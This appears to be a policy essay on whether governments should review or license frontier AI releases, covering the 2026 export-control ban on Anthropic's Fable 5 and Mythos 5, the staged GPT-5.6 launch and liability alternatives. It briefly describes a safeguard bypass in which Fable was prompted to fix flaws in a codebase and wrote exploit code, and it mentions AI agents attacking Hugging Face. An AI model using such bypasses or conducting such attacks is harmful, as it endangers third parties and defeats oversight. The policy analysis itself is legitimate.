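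American drug law shows why it matters whether a company may release a product if the regulator does not act. From 1938, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object to its application within 60 days, although the agency could extend the period. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the safety of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept it off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, so a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it.

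However, an AI regulator could not copy the FDA's timetable. The agency aims to review a standard application in about ten months, and at METR's rate the tasks that leading models complete would become almost seven times as long in that time. Drugs are also easier to approve once and for all, because their composition is fixed and trials can measure how often they help or harm the patients who take them. A company can change an AI model every week, and the model may harm people who have never used it. An AI licence would need a review deadline of weeks and automatic conditions on what the company could change without applying again.

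### Internal models and downloadable weights

A release licence would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. It might also encourage companies to use their strongest models internally for longer. During a 90-day review, a company could use the model under review to help build its successor, and the public would know less about what the company's best model could do.

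Of the powers described here, those in the SAFE draft would address this most directly, because government evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. A coalition including Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also asked for more examination before both kinds of deployment in a September letter to the Senate. The original FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover development and internal use, but the Secretary would first have to learn of the danger. China's measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public.

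Under US drug law, a company must usually tell the FDA and wait 30 days before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency can put the trial on hold. An AI regulator could use a similar wait to review the conditions for a whole class of dangerous tests.

Once a company has released a model's weights for anyone to download, the government can block very little. The company can take its own copy offline but cannot delete the copies others have downloaded, so nobody could carry out a recall if the European Commission ordered one. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

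An emergency order under the original FRONTIER Act would automatically cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so it would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone. An American law would also do little about weights that a foreign company had published abroad. If those foreign models are only a few months behind American ones, blocking an American release delays the spread of a dangerous capability by about that long, though defenders may still be able to use the time.

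Governments therefore have good reason to set a stricter standard for publishing a model's weights than for opening a service that the company can switch off. The original FRONTIER Act takes a small step in this direction by treating the release of weights as a possible "substantial modification". A developer whose model was already available as an online service might have to publish a new risk assessment, but it would not need permission to release the weights.

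Switching off an online service also requires preparation. An emergency order would do little good if the company first had to work out how to comply, especially if agents were running on many computers. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to have a guaranteed way of shutting down their systems. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported the idea. A shutdown tool would not affect copies of the weights outside the company's control.

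### Legal limits in the United States

An American president cannot make licensing compulsory by executive order alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law gave him that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that agencies need clear authority from Congress to make certain decisions of great economic and political significance. Requiring approval for frontier models would probably be such a decision.

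Executive Order 14409 invokes no statute and says it does not create a licence. Just Security argues that courts would quickly have stopped the administration if it had tried to create one by executive order. Other laws may cover part of the problem. In 2026, the Commerce Department used an export law against two Anthropic models, which Lieu's office called awkward. Congress wrote that law to control what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals, so it is a poor basis for deciding what American customers may use.

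States can pass their own safety laws, but Congress can override them. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from requiring certification or any other approval before a release, without creating a federal licence to replace it. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

A licensing requirement that Congress had clearly authorised could still violate the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking or publishing before they do so. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government then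 relaxed the rule. The decision is therefore not a binding precedent.

A developer could argue that blocking a release restricts speech, because weights resemble source code and a model's answers are speech. The government would reply that it was regulating what a model can do. An appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted the program's function. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

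The government's argument is strongest when a law concerns dangerous actions by a model, such as breaking into a hospital's computers without human help. It would be much weaker if officials could refuse a licence because they disliked a model's political answers, as the Chinese rules allow. The argument is also weaker against someone who wants to publish weights for other researchers to study than against a company selling access to an agent. That is a problem for regulators, because publishing weights is the kind of release they can't undo.

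If a court did treat a licence as a restraint on speech, the procedure would also matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films. It held that a censor must act quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the film is not legally protected. A licence that left a developer waiting indefinitely would fail that test. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders might fail it too, because a developer could not ordinarily challenge one in court until the Secretary had issued a final order.

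The closest precedent for blocking dangerous technical information is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge relied on a law that specifically protected nuclear secrets. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The case suggests that a court might block the release of a model that could guide someone through building a biological weapon, if Congress had passed an equally specific law. It also suggests that the order would lose its purpose once people could download another model with the same ability.

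## When voluntary review becomes compulsory

No American law gives the federal government a general power to review frontier models before release, though several bills would create one. In 2026, officials nevertheless took two Anthropic models off the market and delayed an OpenAI release, while calling their review process voluntary.

A review is voluntary if a company can refuse it and remain as free as before to release its model. If officials would respond to a refusal by banning the model or punishing the company, the review is compulsory, whatever they call it. They don't need to make an open threat, because a company that has just seen a competitor's product banned has good reason to expect the same.

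When officials ban a model after a company refuses voluntary review, they may be punishing the refusal or responding to a danger the model poses. To tell which, it helps to know whether officials treated equally capable models the same way, and whether they lifted the ban because the company had removed the danger or because it had promised to cooperate.

### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and gave it only to selected partners for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Companies still chose their own early users at that time, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

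Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the announcement left the White House "scrambling" to understand what Mythos could do. By early May, some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as covered frontier models.

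The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, which gives officials some influence over a choice that Anthropic made alone in April.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The disclaimer covers only that section, and Section 5 preserves every power that departments already have under other laws and prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. The order therefore created no licensing requirement, but it did not stop the Commerce Department from using an export law to impose one, which the department did ten days later.

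Major developers might decline to take part in a system that companies could refuse without penalty, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if they do.

### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report in Dawn, 2026).

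Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. In response to their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, according to the former White House adviser David Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

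At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

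Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. But he did not explain why this made the restrictions necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

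Anthropic set out its objections the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had given it only verbal evidence of a bypass, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen the technique uncover a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It argued that withdrawing models for such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent process set by law.

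Anthropic later tried to reproduce Amazon's result with eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own less capable Haiku 4.5, and found that all eight could write the same exploit code. If so, the ban withheld from Chinese intelligence a capability that a Chinese model already had, which considerably weakens Lutnick's stated reason. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and tested only what Amazon had demonstrated. Officials could reasonably fear that a skilled attacker would get more out of the same technique. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns about the bypass.

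### The terms for lifting it

Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable remained offline. The approved list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

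Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, and the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of even the old safeguards, which had supposedly created an emergency.

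Lutnick's letter also relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The Commerce Department can require a licence again if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails "to adhere to its commitments", according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

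Anthropic separately announced that it would give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help with the tests, and provide computing power for government research. It is unclear whether these promises are among the commitments Lutnick meant. If they are, Anthropic could face a ban if it stops cooperating with a review that the executive order calls voluntary.

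*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) complains that the government has only blunt tools for such cases. Officials could have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique while Fable stayed online. But export law mainly controls who may receive a product, so it is badly suited to ordering a repair.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

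Neither office had the power to ban GPT-5.6, but Lutnick also discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. He wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

The limited preview began on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had known it might need to stagger the release but had not expected to start with only about 20 partners or to have the government approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said the company had accepted the request as the best route to a wider release within weeks, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

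A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Based on its own tests, OpenAI rated Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, below its Critical level for cybersecurity. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to everyone on 9 July. A source called this a "green light" from the administration, but a White House official rejected the term in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted", the official said, and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The White House also said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according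 to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

Because officials say they never made the decision, OpenAI could hardly have appealed against it, and the public cannot hold anyone in government responsible for it.

It is also hard to tell what the review achieved. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). The attack on Hugging Face, in which Sol took part, began two days after the launch, but a review of the public version would probably not have prevented it.

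### The unpublished framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it or who had seen it. On 4 August, officials went through it with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and several smaller companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

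According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the document. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner noted that outsiders did not know whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The public knows about the framework through unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither term. Officials from several agencies, rather than a single office, carry out the review. They want models as close to launch as possible.

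The framework appears to leave out models with downloadable weights, even though nobody can recall those after release. Developers of such models might welcome the lighter treatment, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

The most surprising reported rule, on internal deployment, requires companies to keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, log everyone who uses it, and limit employees' access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own. If so, the rule could stop a company from using the model to build its successor while officials test the current one.

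The rule would apply late, though, because staff may already have used a nearly finished model for months. It also would not cover research models like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether access to a model is an export

American export controls also apply inside the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company, without public comment, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But a letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

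The main legal doubt is whether someone who sends Fable a question receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a strong case that they do not. The deemed-export rule covers the release of technology or source code, and a user sees only the model's answers. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

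The department could reply that foreign users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese companies do this. But if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an answer from Fable one.

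Rozenshtein suggests another argument for the government. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. He considers the legal basis "facially plausible", but this argument supports controlling dangerous answers better than it supports banning all foreign access. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing law had not traditionally covered it.

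A control on the weights would have a stronger legal basis. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so the control would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, possibly including people the company needed to repair the safeguards.

The two provisions Lutnick cited cause further problems. One concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, yet the ban also covered a hospital in Britain. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had first consulted other agencies and notified the public, as they understood the law to require.

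On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued the government over the ban. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful. The department could then use the same power again, and the next company would have no precedent to rely on.

### Licensing or an emergency

This table applies the test of refusal to the four episodes:

| Episode | Probable cost of refusing | Was it voluntary? |
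|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos in April | None, because the company chose the restriction itself | Yes |
| Officials ask Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable | A ban, which came the same day | No |
| Officials ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Possibly a similar ban, though nobody has reported a threat | Formally, but perhaps not in practice |
| Officials invite companies to join the August framework | Possibly a new licence requirement for Anthropic; unknown for others | Doubtful for Anthropic, unclear for others |

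OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the ban on Fable, and it might have agreed to the request anyway. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But it had to answer the request while its main competitor's best models were unavailable.

Critics on the left and the right call the result de facto licensing. Conner makes the fullest case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, even though no single step created a licence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls it a "de facto licensing regime".

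Officials describe the ban on Fable as an emergency measure. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that one official told Politico it was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Sacks maintained that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety. Some outsiders partly agree. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that the order may reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern but thinks it may also have been misguided or disproportionate. Conner himself concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

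The officials' account of 12 June has some support. They had a specific report from a credible company that had invested in Anthropic, and they lifted the ban within 18 days. But they reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also celebrated the ban as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, which makes it harder to believe that the bypass was the only reason for the ban.

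An emergency explains the limits on GPT-5.6 much less convincingly. Nobody had publicly reported a bypass, and officials reportedly acted because of the model's general level of capability. If every model at that level must wait until officials are satisfied, the system works like licensing. By July, it was better described as de facto licensing, even if the ban on Fable began as a response to a real emergency.

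### Access, standards and reasons

Officials obtained extensive access without a law requiring it. CAISI tested both companies' models, and both companies supplied technical staff. But Anthropic received so little evidence in return that it had to guess which report had led to the ban. CAISI may also struggle to keep up as more companies release such models. Its operating budget is $15 million a year, but the Institute for Progress, cited by Axios, estimates that it needs $84 million to carry out the administration's AI plan.

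The dispute over Fable was also hard to settle because nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before the government should act. A source told Axios that an agreed scale might have avoided the export controls. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. It scores a bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
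- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work is needed to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on the last two, since asking a model to fix flaws in some code takes little skill. The 30 June proposal has no rule for combining the scores and no score at which a government should step in. Officials and Anthropic could therefore have agreed on all four scores in June and still disagreed about the ban.

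The four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the missing reasons. Their twelve questions included whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the ban lifted. Public answers would have helped other developers check their own models before release. OpenAI had to find out what officials wanted by negotiating with them, and Altman expected its next release to go more smoothly as a result. A new company that has never negotiated with these officials and cannot read the framework lacks that advantage.

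## Should public bodies decide instead of firms?

After officials had held back GPT-5.6 for two weeks, the White House still insisted that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. The argument that public bodies should make them instead has four premises:

1. Releasing a frontier model can impose grave risks on people who did not agree to them.
2. Bodies answerable to those people should make such decisions, or set the rules for making them.
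3. AI companies are not answerable to those people.
4. Some public bodies are, and they are competent enough for the task.

If all four are true, companies should not make the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model. But officials would not necessarily have to approve each release, because a public body could write the rules and leave companies to apply them.

### Risks that people did not agree to

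A customer who signs up for a chatbot accepts some of its risks, but a hospital that a criminal attacks with the chatbot's help has not. Still, people often impose risks on strangers without their consent, as drivers do to pedestrians, and a rule against all such risks would make ordinary life impossible.

The legal scholar George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) distinguishes these cases by whether the risk is mutual. Drivers endanger one another about equally, and each gets the benefit of driving in return. A pilot endangers people on the ground who pose no similar danger to the pilot. Frontier developers are more like the pilot. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had never put OpenAI at comparable risk. Fletcher concluded that people who impose such one-sided risks should pay for the harm. He did not conclude that they need permission first,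 so his theory supports only part of the case for public control.

Withholding a model, like releasing one, imposes risks on people who did not agree to them. A hospital, for example, might have used the model to find weaknesses in its computers before an attacker did. Officials therefore have good reason to consider the harm of waiting, but that does not justify leaving the choice to the company, which earns money from releasing a model and usually none from withholding it.

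The argument for letting public bodies decide covers only a few AI models, because most pose no grave risk. Much of the evidence about those few comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI, for example, concluded that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks.

### Who is entitled to a say

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. If this principle also applies to companies, the people a model endangers should have a say in its release.

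Robert Nozick gave a counterexample in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to the idea that people are entitled to a say in any decision that greatly affects them. Four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. The decision is hers, and a company could similarly claim that its model is its property to sell.

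But people have a right not to die in an attack, whereas the rejected suitors had no right to marry her. A more plausible rule would give a say only to people whose safety or other basic rights a decision endangers. A rival company that would lose customers to a better model would then have no claim to a vote on that model's release.

Other theorists hold that people are entitled to a say only in laws they must obey. A company that releases a model does not order anyone to do anything, so on this view the public has no direct claim to decide on a release, though it does have a claim to decide the law on releases. Both theories therefore support public control over the rules, but only Dahl's clearly supports public control over individual releases.

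Rules and individual decisions also require different kinds of judgment, which is a practical reason to treat them separately. The rules have to specify how much risk is acceptable, which harms count and who has to prove what. Technical knowledge can inform those choices, but an engineer has no better claim than a nurse to decide how many lives a faster release is worth. An individual decision may depend on whether a particular model can break into a power network, which is mostly a question of fact that the company's own engineers may be best able to answer.

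The vaguer a rule is, the stronger the case for having a public body apply it as well as the company. Companies could apply a precise rule themselves, with inspectors checking afterwards, but AI rules are not yet precise. If a law forbade releasing any model that creates an "unreasonable" risk of catastrophe, the company's head of safety would in effect be deciding what "unreasonable" means.

### What the companies want

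OpenAI and Anthropic both say that governments should set the rules. They disagree about who should decide on a release.

OpenAI's June blueprint says democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms", not private companies acting alone. But it would leave release decisions to developers and require them to publish what CAISI found and how they responded. OpenAI also warns against relying on a "single institutional gatekeeper". A company that ignored a warning would have to defend its decision publicly, but only after the model was in use.

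Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that releases should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety" if models do not meet high standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's proposal covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if their developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Its rules would address biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. Anthropic (2026) says it is more confident about some parts of the proposal than others.

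*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation and warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says his ideas have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The company's leaked draft bill was reportedly much weaker than its public position, so legislators should judge the company by the text it lobbies for.

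### How far companies answer to the public

A company's directors normally answer to its shareholders, but a nonprofit's board once controlled OpenAI's business and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission of benefiting humanity. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The board's formal duty to humanity gave it little power against employees and investors who could leave.

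Anthropic and the main business of OpenAI are now public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so an injured outsider, such as a hospital, cannot. Shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

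Anthropic also designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which makes them more independent of investors. But they choose their own successors, so the public cannot replace them.

OpenAI has a closer link to elected officials. When it restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security issues. Voters elect both attorneys general, so the commitment provides some public accountability. But it covers only one company and relies on officials from two states, who would probably learn of a bad decision only afterwards.

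The people a company endangers can hold it to account mainly through the courts. They can buy shares if the company is listed, but investors with more money get more votes. Customers can switch to another company, but bystanders don't have that option because they weren't buying anything from it.

### Leaving release to liability law

The most serious alternative to a public decision is to let companies release what they like and make them pay for any harm. The decision then rests with the company, which knows most about its model and doesn't have to wait for a regulator, and no official can do favours for a friend. Liability can also cover harms that nobody thought to test for. In a survey by Anthropic, Americans ranked holding AI companies legally liable for harm as the best way to ensure that AI benefits humanity, with 47% choosing it.

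Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent disasters that would cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could spend $3 billion on a safeguard that removes a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage. The safeguard would prevent an average of $10 billion in harm, more than three times its cost. But the company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so the safeguard saves it an average of only $1 billion, and skipping it is cheaper.

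In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was also risking a catastrophe too large to pay for. The added damages would reflect that larger risk. Hugging Face's own losses may have been modest, for example, but OpenAI could also have owed damages for the worse attacks that the same carelessness might have caused. Companies would then pay before a catastrophe instead of after it. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that had never happened, which is at least as hard as an examiner's job.

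Victims also have to prove what caused their loss. This is difficult if the attacker used several models, and the company will argue that the attacker is to blame. Even if they win, compensation is a poor substitute for preventing an attack that would kill thousands of people.

Legislatures can combine liability with a public power to block releases. American nuclear operators need a licence, and they must also carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide roughly $16 billion after an accident. For AI, liability is well suited to harms that would be expensive for a company but wouldn't ruin it. A public power to block is easier to justify for the few models that could cause greater harm.

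### Which public body

"The government" could mean several bodies, which answer to different people and are good at different things.

| Body | Whom it answers to | What it could do well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters | Decide how much risk is acceptable and which harms count | Too slow to judge individual models |
| Independent agency | The legislature and the courts | Judge individual models under published rules | Companies or the president may gain influence over it |
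| President | Voters, but in a second term never again | Act within hours in an emergency | One person can reward friends and punish critics |
| Court | Higher courts and the law | Check whether a company or an official obeyed the law | Acts only when someone sues |
| Citizens' assembly | Nobody directly, although its members resemble the public | Advise on choices that divide the public | Has no staff, and nobody can vote its members out |

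A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen at random, who hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland convened one with 99 citizens in 2016. It recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on most abortions, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. A similar group could advise on how many weeks of delay are worth a given reduction in risk, but it would be poorly suited to deciding whether Astra's safeguards worked.

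The best arrangement is for the legislature to write the rules, an agency to apply them to individual cases and the courts to settle disputes. In the United States, Congress has hardly begun to write the rules. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes Congress as "missing in action", although it is the only branch that could create and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license models.

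An agency that is independent by law may not be independent in practice. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, even though the law allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The original FRONTIER Act would not set up an independent agency. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce, who serves the president, would appoint the new Under Secretary for AI Security.

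### Whether officials know enough

Companies employ more AI experts than any government does, and some agencies have been losing the ones they had. Executive Order 14409 gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency a role in developing the classified tests. The Brennan Center notes that the agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office.

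A public body with a veto could help even if it judged models less well than the company does, because the company would still make its own decision first. Suppose a company holds back half of its dangerous models, and an agency that is worse at spotting them blocks 40% of the rest. The share of dangerous models that reach the public falls from 50% to 30%.

Giving an agency the power to block releases only helps if it can tell unsafe models from safe ones better than chance. If it blocked 40% of unsafe models and also 40% of safe ones, the company could do as well by choosing at random which models to withhold. An agency that has lost its experts may do little better than that, so Congress should not grant the power to block without the money and special pay needed to use it competently.

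### Capture by the industry

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. For example, from 1950 to 1974 the US Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start a scheduled domestic airline, and it approved none of them.

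David Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting something similar. He calls an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the notoriously slow American offices that license drivers, and predicts that models would wait in line while China raced ahead. He considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and help smaller ones, usually by exempting developers with low revenue or training costs. Kahn (2026) takes Amodei's side in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

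The exemptions address part of the objection by protecting small start-ups, but a company that grows past the threshold would face the full cost of the rules just as it became a serious competitor. An agency could reduce that cost by paying for the first review of a new developer's model.

Influence can also make a regulator too lenient. Sacks left his White House post in March. According to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, he still played a key role in delaying the executive order and dropped his opposition only when officials shortened the review. AI developers have also made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions.

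*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns of the opposite danger, that a government will capture the companies. Each company negotiates alone, without a shared standard, so officials can put pressure on whichever one is weakest. A company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk is in no position to refuse an informal request.

Leaving decisions to companies would not solve the problem of industry influence, because the industry would then control the decisions directly. Published rules would help more, because a lenient or vindictive decision is much easier to spot when outsiders can compare it with the rule.

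### Political abuse and secrecy

A president who controls releases could misuse that control. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives examples. Under the current system, the president could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and give it a new model before an election, while denying it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or demand certain political content as a condition of release.

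Nobody has shown that any of this has happened. But the Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. That ruling is a strong reason to doubt that the current White House would decide fairly about Anthropic's models.

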